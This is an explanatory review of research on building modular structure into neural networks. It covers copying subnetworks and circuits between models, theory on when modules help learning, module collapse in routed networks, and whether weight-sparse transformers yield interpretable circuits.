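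The copied part may not work properly at first, because the weights outside the mask were close to zero during the mask search but are random in the new network. Suppose the copied part includes unit b1 of the AND/OR network with separate halves, which computes a1 + a2. In the new network, b1 might start out as a1 + a2 + 0.3·a3 − 0.2·a4, so x3 and x4 would affect it until training shrank the two extra weights. The network could also learn to compute its output without b1. Zhang and colleagues call the copied part a soft inductive bias because it makes some solutions easier to reach without forcing the network to use them.

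### Learning a rule from ambiguous examples

The first test used the ambiguous arithmetic task, in which the intended rule is a² + ab modulo 7 but a and b are equal in the 1,000 basic examples. The donor was a small transformer that had learned a related rule, a + ab modulo 7, from 200,000 of the million possible pairs of numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained a mask on 50,000 examples of ab alone. The resulting subnetworks computed ab almost perfectly with 3.2% to 7.7% of the weights in the masked layers.

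They copied these subnetworks into new transformers with 2 to 12 layers, then trained each transformer on the 1,000 ambiguous examples and between 10 and 10,000 ordinary ones, in which a and b could differ. With 1,000 ordinary examples, the networks with the copied part were nearly perfect, while networks trained from scratch averaged 50.6% accuracy. Networks trained from scratch never became perfect, even with 10,000 ordinary examples.

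The rules 2a², 2b² and a² + b² also fit the ambiguous examples, and each agrees with the intended rule for 13 of the 49 possible pairs of remainders, so a network that learned one of them would score about 27%. The networks trained from scratch had therefore learned something from the ordinary examples, but the score doesn't show what. They may have followed a wrong rule on some inputs, or no consistent rule. The number of extra examples a network needs is a practical measure of bias, but it depends on both which rule the network prefers and how fast it learns.

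The copied part can't resolve the ambiguity by itself. When a and b are equal, 2ab also fits, so a network that already has a part for ab might learn 2ab instead. Zhang and colleagues note that a strong enough bias would make the ordinary examples unnecessary, but that theirs is not that strong.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a related test of how a trained model generalises after fine-tuning on a small set of examples. With 100 examples from the board game Othello, the results depended on how long the fine-tuning lasted. Between 10 and 500 steps, a recurrent network's score for treating equivalent positions alike fell from 0.76 to 0.55, while its score for telling different positions apart rose from 0.63 to 0.87. The test therefore measures the combined bias of the network and the way it is fine-tuned.

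### Does it have to be the right part?

Zhang and colleagues compared the ab part with several alternatives.

- **The whole donor.** Copying all of it worked no better than copying the ab part.
- **A random part, frozen.** This part had the same number of weights in each layer as the ab part. Networks with it needed about six times as much data to become perfect, though they still did better than networks trained from scratch.
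- **A random part, free to change.** This worked about as well as copying the whole donor, but not as well as the ab part.
- **The ab part, free to change.** This made little difference.

The sixfold gap is weaker evidence that the right part matters than it looks, because freezing explains some of it. A random selection of weights probably computes nothing useful by itself, and freezing stops training from repairing it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting with weights from a related network. The best evidence that the ab part contains a reusable computation is that it worked equally well when frozen.

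The method also worked when the researchers copied the ab part into networks learning a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Copying an a² part from a network trained on a² + b² helped when data were scarce, but results varied more and the networks never became perfect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this donor network may have learned a different structure from the one the new tasks need, because a² + b² never multiplies the two inputs together.

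They also tried the a² part on a³ + ab as an example of an irrelevant subtask. It helped less than the ab part but more than random weights. This isn't a clean control, though, because a³ + ab equals a(a² + b), so a² could be a useful intermediate step. Similarly, the original donor may never have computed ab, because its rule, a + ab, equals a(1 + b). The mask could still have found a part that does, since a mask can sometimes find a working subnetwork even in a random network. That would be a serious problem for explaining how the donor works, but a part that computes ab is useful for biasing a new network whether or not the donor computed ab itself.

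Removing the ab part from a finished network would have shown whether the network still depended on it. Zhang and colleagues did not report this test.

### From texture to shape

The second experiment was an attempt to change which features image classifiers use. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely mainly on texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Zhang and colleagues wanted to copy only the weights that use shape.

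To find them, the researchers removed almost all the texture from photographs. They used a program called Segment Anything to divide each photograph into regions, then filled each region with its average colour. They trained masks on about 13,900 of these flattened images, using two pretrained donors: ResNet18, a convolutional network, and ViT-base, a transformer for images. The masks kept about 15% of the weights. These weights alone classified 73.8% of the flattened images correctly for ResNet18 and 76.1% for ViT, compared with 36.8% and 57.3% for the full donors. Masks on random networks reached only about 35%, so the donors' training mattered.

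The new networks then trained on 213,000 ordinary photographs from 16 classes. The table compares them with three alternatives: the pretrained donor with only its final layer retrained, the donor fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary and flattened images, and a network trained from scratch on the ordinary photographs.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Flattened images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, pretrained | 95.4% | 36.8% |
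| ResNet18, fine-tuned on the mixture | 91.9% | 38.3% |
| ResNet18, from scratch | 68.9% | 24.7% |
| ResNet18, copied part | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| ViT, pretrained | 97.1% | 57.3% |
| ViT, fine-tuned on the mixture | 84.3% | 35.1% |
| ViT, from scratch | 58.4% | 23.4% |
| ViT, copied part | 83.4% | 66.0% |

Copying the part improved accuracy on both flattened images and ordinary photographs for both architectures, compared with training from scratch. Compared with the pretrained networks, it raised accuracy on flattened images by 18.8 points for ResNet18 and 8.7 for ViT, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 14 points. That is a large loss, because anyone who copies the part must already have the pretrained network.

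Zhang and colleagues also emphasise data efficiency, because the pretrained ResNet18 had trained on 1.28 million images and the pretrained ViT on 14.2 million. But the copied weights come from those pretrained networks, so the new networks benefit indirectly from that data.

The new networks never trained on flattened images directly, but the researchers used flattened images to choose which weights to copy. A mask has an adjustable number for every weight it covers, so fitting one is a form of training. The fine-tuned networks also trained on the same flattened images, but these made up only about 7% of their training mixture. In a fairer comparison, the researchers would first fine-tune a donor on flattened images alone and then continue with ordinary photographs.

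The copied part of ResNet18 scored 73.8% alone but 55.6% once the rest of the network had trained around it. For ViT, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 66.0%. Freezing the copied weights doesn't stop the new weights from learning to use texture.

### When shape and texture disagree

Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks on cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a dog with an elephant's skin. They reported how often each network classified the images by shape, and a "robustness" score for how often it did not classify them by texture. The next table replaces robustness with the share of images classified by texture, which is 100% minus robustness.

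| Network | Named the shape | Named the texture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, pretrained | 18.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet18, from scratch | 15.9% | 24.7% |
| ResNet18, copied part | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| ViT, pretrained | 28.5% | 26.2% |
| ViT, from scratch | 12.1% | 29.7% |
| ViT, copied part | 20.0% | 27.9% |

For ResNet18, the copied part raised the share of shape answers and halved the share of texture answers. But the network trained from scratch gave almost as few texture answers, even though it was worse at recognising shapes. A network can score well on robustness by being inaccurate, since random guessing among 16 classes would avoid the texture answer about 94% of the time. The increase in shape answers is therefore better evidence of a shape bias than the drop in texture answers.

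ViT named the shape less often than its pretrained version did, and the texture slightly more often. It improved only on flattened images, the kind the researchers had used to fit the mask.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question both the test and the original claim about texture. They point out that cue-conflict images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the textures often contain pieces of outlines. They removed one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. A ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the shuffled images. They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can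 reduce this dependence.

The pretrained ResNet18 kept only about 39% of its accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' flattened images. The networks and tests differ, but the gap suggests that flattening removes more than texture, probably including shading and fine edges inside each region. The copied "shape" part may actually recognise objects from patches of plain colour.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that even people struggle to recognise the cues in many cue-conflict images. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in only 4% of these images, compared with 46% in a new set with clearer shapes. Differences of eight or nine points on the older test are therefore fairly weak evidence of a change in bias.

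### Copying whole layers

Follow-up work has copied larger and easier-to-find parts of transformers. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny transformers on simple symbol tasks. They then copied either the attention layers or the MLP layers (which process each position separately) into new networks, without freezing any weights.

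One donor had learned to repeat a sequence. The new task was to recall which value was paired with a given marker in a long list. Copying the whole donor gave 18.8% accuracy, but copying only its attention layers gave 99.0%. The donor's MLP layers had apparently learned something that interfered with the new task, so the choice of which layers to copy can greatly affect the result.

They also combined two donors, taking attention layers from a network that had learned to remove repeated symbols and MLP layers from one that had learned to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Across four tasks, the combination averaged 89.3%, compared with 80.6% for the best part from a single donor. But on addition with reversed digits, the combination scored 82.9%, while the whole cellular-automaton donor scored 91.0%.

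*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to ordinary text and code. For text, copying only the MLP layers worked best. The new model reached the usual loss with 42% of the usual text, compared with 55% when they copied the whole donor. In the experiments on small tasks, shuffling the copied weights within each layer removed most of the benefit, so the benefit did not come only from a good range of weight sizes.

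This approach doesn't require a mask or a dataset for the subtask. But a whole type of layer is a very coarse part to copy, and it can be copied without identifying what it computes, so the approach gives less control over which solution the new network learns.

### Copying a known circuit

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) copied something much more specific, the induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. After "a b c a b", it predicts c. An early attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, marks each token with the token before it. A later head then finds an earlier position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there.

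Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of a trained language model, the donor, into randomly initialized networks. The donor had 127 million parameters and had trained on 100 million words of English. The new networks then trained on another 30 million words with a new vocabulary, and the researchers compared their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Copying the whole donor improved perplexity over a random start, and the table shows how much of that improvement each part provided.

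| Copied part | Share of the whole donor's gain |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| Six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% |
| Circuit built by hand | 102% |

The heads helped little without the first layer, which supplies a constant signal that they depend on. In the reverse test, the researchers replaced the first layer and the six heads in the donor with random weights, and only 6% of the donor's gain remained.

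For the last row, they wrote the circuit into a random network by hand, using measurements from the donor but none of its weights. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a computation itself can transfer, because the hand-built circuit contains no trained weights. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic test, even a random part carried weights from a related network.

The benefit shrank with more training, though. After 10 million words, the best English donor lowered perplexity by 45%, but after 300 million words the gain was only about 1%. Networks with random starting weights form their own induction circuits during training, so in this case the bias mostly saved time. A bias between two solutions that fit the data equally well might last longer, because more data wouldn't favor either one, but these experiments didn't test that.

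The size of the benefit also depends on the network used for comparison. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced an earlier result in which training on cellular automata before text lowered perplexity by 5.4%. They then chose smaller random starting values for the vectors that represent tokens, and the gap closed. With the best starting weights for each method, training on artificial data first still helped when the text was limited to 50 or 100 million tokens, but not with a billion.

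This doesn't directly contradict Jiang and colleagues, who used different artificial data and found gains with up to about 10 billion tokens. But it is a good reason for caution about any comparison against training from scratch. Varying the scale of the random weights would also help check Zhang and colleagues' 50.6%.

### What the method requires

Subtask Induction works only if someone can name a useful subtask and produce examples of it. In the arithmetic test, the new network needed only 2,000 examples, but training the mask took 50,000 and training the donor took 200,000. The method saves data overall only if the donor already exists or if examples of the subtask are easy to produce. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for parts without using labelled subtasks, which Neural Sculpting does in very small networks.

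The choice of examples also affects which part the search finds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found with different versions of the same task. For each pair, it took the most important 5% of edges in each circuit and divided the number in both by the number in at least one. The average was between 0.30 and 0.66. A mask fitted on sketches might therefore keep rather different "shape" weights from one fitted on flattened photographs.

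The two networks must also have the same architecture, because each copied weight needs a matching place in the new network. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by learning a mapping from the important components of a small language model to those of a larger one. On tasks not used to train the mapping, circuits mapped from a Llama model with one billion parameters to one with three billion averaged 0.44 on a measure of faithfulness. Circuits found directly in the larger model averaged 0.38, and a random mapping gave 0.25. Results were worse when the models differed more in size, and for Qwen models. But the method transfers only the location of a circuit, so it can't give a new network the ability to perform the subtask.

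*Training the Untrainable* (2024) trains one network to match the internal activity of another, called the guide, instead of copying its weights. This works between different architectures, and even an untrained guide can pass on the biases of its architecture. In fully connected networks, guidance during only the first 150 training steps was enough to prevent overfitting. But the guide passes on general tendencies rather than a single chosen subtask, which a mask isolates.

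## Does building in a task's structure improve learning?

Building in a task's structure can greatly reduce the data and training time a network needs, at least on small tasks whose structure the researchers already know. Giving a network modules without specifying what each one should do works much less reliably. The network may use only some of the modules, or use all of them without each having a distinct function.

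### From a dense network to shared modules

In their 2025 follow-up to Neural Sculpting, Patil and colleagues asked how much structure a designer has to supply. On tasks with a simple, known modular structure, they compared networks ranging from an ordinary dense network, with no task structure built in, to a hierarchically modular one with sparse connections and shared modules. Reusing modules significantly improved learning efficiency and generalisation, and networks that did so excelled when data were scarce. Patil and colleagues attribute this to specialised modules and less redundancy in the network.

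The AND/OR task shows why sharing could matter so much. Its two halves compute the same function on different pairs of inputs, so a designer could build one module and apply it to both pairs. The table below compares three designs with the same layer sizes as before. The last column gives the average number of random examples needed for every case that a design treats separately to appear at least once.

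| Built in | Weights to learn | Examples until every case has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 54 |
| Two separate halves | 24 | 10 |
| One module applied to both pairs | 12 | 4 |

A learner with no built-in assumptions has to treat all 16 rows of the truth table as different cases. With separate halves, each half has only four cases, and every example gives a shared module two of them. Real networks can often generalize to rows that weren't in their training data, so the dense network may need far fewer than 54 examples. But the order of the three designs is still a reasonable guide to how sharing can reduce the number of examples needed.

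Neural Sculpting doesn't count this kind of reuse, and ordinary training doesn't seem to produce it. Csordás and colleagues found that their networks learned separate adders instead of reusing one. A designer can force the reuse by sharing the weights.

Separation can also speed up learning without any sharing. In one experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network with two hidden layers of 200 units was trained to output x² and y² from two numbers, x and y. In the 1,000 training examples, y was zero 99% of the time, leaving only about ten examples for learning y². In almost all of 100 runs with different random seeds, the network took at least twice as long to learn y² as to learn x². The paper calls this pattern the domino effect. If we know that each output needs only one input, we can split the network into two unconnected subnetworks. This speeds up training because the network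 no longer has to learn x² before it can learn y².

### How much data does each extra input cost?

In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy and colleagues (2024) proved that for modular tasks, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the task's dimension, meaning the number of independent quantities that make up its input. For a modular network, the number of examples doesn't depend on the dimension.

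The proof makes some strong assumptions. It treats a network as a weighted sum of fixed features, which makes the mathematics tractable but ignores how real networks change their features during training. It also assumes that the task is a sum of modules, each of which depends on only a few weighted combinations of the inputs.

For a rough count, suppose that a function of one input is a weighted sum of a constant, a sine and a cosine, and that a function of several inputs is a weighted sum of products of these terms, with one term for each input. With m inputs there are 3^m products, and a learner needs about one example per product to learn its weight. If the task is instead a sum of four modules that each receive two numbers, there are 4 × 3² = 36 products, however many inputs the task has.

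| Inputs | Products without modules | Products with four modules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 36 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 36 |
| 16 | 43,046,721 | 36 |

The count leaves out the difficulty of finding the right combinations of inputs for each module. A modular network that starts from random combinations may never find them by ordinary training, so Boopathy and colleagues developed a rule for choosing better starting combinations.

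Before the main training begins, the rule adjusts the combinations of inputs so that the modules could fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. Ordinary training then starts from those combinations. For example, suppose the answer is a wave that depends only on x1 + x2. A module that receives x1 + x2 can fit it with small weights. If the module receives x1 − x2 instead, two examples with very different answers can give it almost the same input, and only large weights can fit both.

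Boopathy and colleagues tested the rule on sums of sine waves and on Compositional CIFAR-10, in which a network classifies several small photographs at once. The rule improved generalisation on both, including on examples unlike those in training. But the sine-wave task has exactly the form the theory assumes, and Compositional CIFAR-10 comes close because each label depends on only one part of the input, so neither task tests how the rule performs when the assumed form is wrong.

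### Can one network do just as well?

Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021), in *One Network Fits All?*, came to a different conclusion about unrelated tasks. They gave one ordinary two-layer network a task code along with each input, and proved that learning many tasks together doesn't fundamentally impair training for a broad family of tasks and codes.

The amount of data needed depends on the codes. If each task's examples form a clearly separate cluster and the tasks are simple linear classifications, the data needed is the sum of what the individual tasks need, so splitting the network by task would save little data. But if a decision tree determines the task, the data needed grows as d^h, where d is the number of attributes in the code and h is the number of attributes checked in turn. With ten attributes, going from h = 2 to h = 3 doubles the number of tasks from four to eight but multiplies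 the data needed by about ten. Agarwala and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable for their method.

They also point out that efficient methods for learning decision trees already exist, and that the individual tasks are easy once someone has sorted the examples by task. So when learning requires a lot of data, most of it is used to work out which task each example belongs to, information that a designer could supply.

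The two theories are compatible. Agarwala and colleagues' guarantees cover functions that are simple in a precise mathematical sense, which the networks can learn from modest amounts of data even when the functions have many inputs. The exponential growth in Boopathy and colleagues' theory comes from a network that has to allow for every possible interaction between its inputs. Which theory better fits a real task depends on how complicated the task's interactions are, which usually nobody knows beforehand. Agarwala and colleagues also conclude that if brains learn in a similar way, difficulty in learning can't by itself explain why brains are modular.

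### When does a learner find the true modules?

In the work described so far, the designer supplied at least the general form of the modules. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) asked when a network can discover modules from examples and then combine them in new ways, in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*.

They used a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network. In its simplest form it stores M complete sets of weights, Θ1 to ΘM, and mixes them in proportions z1 to zM:

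W = z1 × Θ1 + z2 × Θ2 + … + zM × ΘM

Each module here is one of the stored sets, a layer of weights rather than a group of units. Each task combines the modules in particular proportions. A "teacher" hypernetwork with known modules generates the tasks, and a "student" hypernetwork receives only their inputs and outputs. The student has to learn its own modules and find the proportions for each task.

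With unlimited examples of each training task, a student that fits them all perfectly can solve every other mixture of the modules if three main conditions hold (there are also some technical ones):

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The training tasks are connected, so that no set of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
- The student has no more modules or hidden units than the teacher.

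The second condition is the least obvious. Suppose there are six modules, and training covers mixtures of 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. This includes every module, but the student will probably fail on a mixture of 1 and 6, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. The student may have stored modules 1 to 3 with its hidden units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Each order works within its own set, but adding module 1 to module 6 combines weights that belong to different units. Including mixtures of 3 and 4 in training forces all six modules to share one order.

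For pairs of modules, the theorem requires only three randomly chosen mixtures of each pair that appears in training, so the five pairs in this example need 15 training tasks. A chain of 20 modules has 19 adjacent pairs and would need 57 tasks, even though 20 modules have more than a million possible subsets.

But the student doesn't necessarily recover the teacher's modules one by one. Schug and colleagues proved only that its modules are linear combinations of the teacher's. For example, the student's first module might be the sum of two true modules and its second the difference between them. The student can still produce every mixture, because half the sum of its two modules is the first true module and half their difference is the second. But anyone who inspected its modules separately would see blends, much like the functions that Saha and colleagues could separate only after a linear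 map. Schug and colleagues leave open whether such modules are interpretable.

### Tests with limited data

Schug and colleagues then dropped the assumption of unlimited data. They compared hypernetworks with two methods that have no separate modules. MAML learns initial weights and then adjusts them for each task, while ANIL learns features that all tasks share and gives each task its own final layer. They tested every method on module combinations left out of training.

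The hypernetworks were accurate on the new combinations, while MAML and ANIL failed. When one module never appeared in training, the hypernetworks did worse than MAML and ANIL. Hypernetworks also did poorly when every training task used just one module, which the theory predicts because such tasks are never connected. With connected tasks, a linear formula could recover the true proportions almost perfectly from the student's proportions. This worked even for a nonlinear hypernetwork, which the theory doesn't cover.

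The teacher in these tests was itself a hypernetwork, which gave the modular students an advantage. Two tests in small grid worlds were less favourable to them. In one, an agent's preferences for coloured objects combined up to three of eight hidden components. In the other, a goal consisted of a maze, a target object, an action and a quarter of the grid. The hypernetworks did better on new combinations in both tests. In the preference test, splitting the components into unconnected clusters raised the error noticeably, even though training included about as many combinations.

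*Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different kind of experiment. Each task pairs one sensory cue with one motor cue, so three of each give nine tasks. Richer and more connected sets of tasks improved performance on new tasks and reduced forgetting of old ones, most of all in models that use attention. Connected training tasks may therefore help models other than hypernetworks.

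A student slightly larger than the teacher learned better than one of the same size, because good solutions were easier to find in training. But when tasks either included a module or left it out, performance fell once the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden units or more than twice its modules, and adjusting weight decay didn't help. When tasks could combine modules in continuously varying proportions, extra size didn't hurt performance. So unless the proportions vary continuously, a designer needs at least a rough idea of how many modules to expect.

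The theorem covers mixtures of any number of modules, but in practice the trained students got worse when a new task combined more modules than had been combined in training. The amount of data needed also seemed to grow unfavourably with the number of modules. The theorem applies to a student that already fits perfectly, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient training will produce one.

### Module collapse

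Modular networks, such as the mixture-of-experts models used in language modelling, often need a router to decide which module handles each example. If the router and the modules learn together, a module that starts slightly better can get more examples, improve faster, and so get still more. Eventually the other modules may receive almost nothing. This is called module collapse, and it leaves a network that has several modules but works mostly as a single block.

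Synced's *Yoshua Bengio Team’s Large-Scale Analysis Reveals the Benefits of Modularity and Sparsity* (2022) describes a study of this problem by Mittal and colleagues, called *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*. Their artificial tasks followed several rules, and each example carried a marker for the rule that applied to it. They compared four designs:

- a single network without modules
- modules with a router that saw the whole example
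- modules with a router that saw only the marker
- modules with the correct routing fixed in advance

One of their measures of collapse adds up how far each underused module falls short of an equal share of the examples. With M modules, the total is multiplied by M/(M − 1), so a score of 0 means equal use and 1 means one module gets every example. If four modules get 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the examples, the shortfalls from 25% are 5, 15 and 25 points, and the score is 0.45 × 4/3 = 0.6.

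A router that picked modules at random would use them equally and score 0, even though no module had a job of its own, so Mittal and colleagues separately measured how well modules matched rules. Correct routing gave the best results, especially when there were many rules. Networks that learned their own routing had both collapse and poor specialisation, so they got only part of the possible benefit. Mittal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which learned routing often did no better than random routing, and suggest that poor specialisation may be why.

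This is good evidence that the difficulty lies in training, since the same modules did better when researchers specified which examples they should handle. It also means that modular networks can do worse than expected even on tasks that suit them perfectly. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, makes the same distinction, finding that an architecture's design can guarantee that its modules combine but not that they specialise. Modular wiring didn't guarantee specialisation in Béna and Goodman's networks either.

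Schug and colleagues describe a form of collapse that you couldn't detect by measuring how equally the modules are used. If a student has more modules than there are training tasks, it can devote one module to each task. It then uses every module and solves every training task, but learns nothing about what the tasks have in common. Preventing this requires more varied tasks or fewer modules. Forcing the router to use the modules equally wouldn't help.

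### Could pruning supply the structure?

These approaches differ in how much someone has to know before training.

| Approach | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Separate subnetworks | Which inputs each output needs |
| Hierarchy with shared modules | The parts, their connections and which parts do the same job |
| Modules with fixed routing | Which module handles each example |
| Boopathy and colleagues' rule | The number of modules and how many numbers each receives |
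| Schug and colleagues' hypernetworks | A rough number of modules, and tasks that cover and connect them |

*Modular meta-learning* (2018) is less demanding than most of these. Its designers write a few lines of code describing how a structure may be modified, and the method searches for a suitable arrangement of modules. They consider this little more work than specifying an ordinary network, but someone still has to choose which arrangements are possible.

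Neural Sculpting could in principle provide some of the missing information. Its modules show which inputs belong together and which results feed which later parts, so a designer could build a new network with the same layout. No one appears to have published an experiment that does this. In their 2025 study, Patil and colleagues built in structure they already knew. Wu's team probably ran the closest test. In that test, a learned pattern of connections helped a network relearn from reset weights, but the team didn't find the pattern by pruning.

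Pruning starts from a network that has already learned the task, so it can't reduce the data needed to learn it. It could help only with later tasks that have the same structure, such as a new set of images that combine in the same way. The recovered layout also doesn't show which modules do the same job, and much of the benefit seems to come from sharing those modules. In the AND/OR network, a designer could run both halves on the same four pairs of inputs and see that the outputs match. Larger modules would be harder to compare, since they might perform the same operation but encode the result differently.

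The third difficulty is that a missing connection may make the task impossible to learn, whereas an unnecessary one only makes the network need somewhat more data. Zhou and colleagues' extracted graphs missed real edges more often than they added false ones, which is the more harmful error if someone hard-wires the result. A safer design would start with the recovered connections at full strength and the others very weak, so that training could restore a link that pruning had wrongly removed. A first test could take the Boolean tasks from Neural Sculpting and change the gates inside the sub-functions. It would then compare how many rows of the new truth table a network needs with the recovered layout, the correct layout, and a random layout with the same number of edges.

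## Does weight sparsity make language models easier to understand?

Weight sparsity seems to make simple behaviours easier to trace in small language models. The main evidence is that researchers can cut a sparse model down to a much smaller circuit that still does a given task. But that circuit can work differently from the full model. Ordinary models may also be easier to understand than researchers used to think, at least when studied one neuron at a time.

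### Training with very few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They set the number of nonzero weights directly, whereas an L1 penalty produces zeros indirectly. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if its next update made it large enough. They let all the weights be nonzero at first, then gradually tightened the limit over the first half of training.

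Every layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results back. In an ordinary model, each neuron (a hidden unit in an MLP layer) connects to every entry, or channel, in this list, so the model can spread one concept over many channels and use one neuron for many purposes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the team's hypothesis that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, will be easier to understand.

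The models' activations were also mildly restricted, with about one in four nonzero in most places. Gao and colleagues left one part dense, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't need to memorise common token pairs.

### A circuit for each task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For example, it has to decide whether a variable holds a set or a string, or whether a line should end in a colon.

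For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask over its nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The training aimed to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes. They held each removed node at its average value over the training data instead of setting it to zero. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which a model would get if it always gave the right token a probability of about 86%.

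When a sparse and a dense model were equally good at predicting code, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

For each model and task, the researchers tuned the search settings over 256 pruning runs, and they rescaled the pruned model's outputs afterwards. This gives the method a fair chance of finding small circuits in the dense models, but also many chances to find a circuit that merely happens to work.

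### How one model closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely.

1. The opening token writes to the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read it. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
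3. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies the recorded type to the current position.
4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

An attention head gives each earlier position a share of its attention based on how well a "key" there matches a "query" at the current position. Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94% of the attention. If the recorded type is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head passes on 0.94 or −0.94.

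Gao and colleagues treated the query as a constant in this account, which is a good approximation but not exact. When they fixed the query at one value for all the training data, the loss rose by about a fifth as much as it did when they removed the head's output.

### An explanation that predicts mistakes

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

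Averaging weakens the signal as the list gets longer. If the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for everything else, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket among 10. A long nested list should therefore look flat to the model. Gao and colleagues found that the full model, with nothing removed, did make this mistake on long lists, and that its errors tracked the size of the averaged signal. They could also make it treat a flat list as nested by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

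This is better evidence than the circuit's small size, because the explanation predicted something new about the full model. The explanation still leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons from other layers, and the researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand.

### What the sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues expect some of this gap to be permanent and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

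For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, presumably because those weights can go in more places. But the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. More training data also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

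One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the pair so that a computation could start in one model and switch to the other at a bridge, with nearly the same output.

They then changed one channel in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quote made the dense model much more likely to predict a single quote after a double one. Changing a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a smaller effect. These results are promising, but the researchers picked both channels by hand. The results also show only that the two models hold matching information at certain points, so the dense model might still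 compute it differently in between.

### Does the circuit show what the model does?

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication using models trained on short English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less. The circuits also looked interpretable.

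The replicator then tried a nonsense version of a task in which the model chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. In the nonsense version, the pruned model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible task needed only about 10 nodes, so the search does find real skills more easily, but a method for explaining a model shouldn't find a circuit for the nonsense task at all. Masks that find working subnetworks in random networks have the same problem.

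Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. One node responded to questions in the pruned model, but its activity in the full model didn't distinguish questions from statements. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names, so the model no longer needed to find the name.

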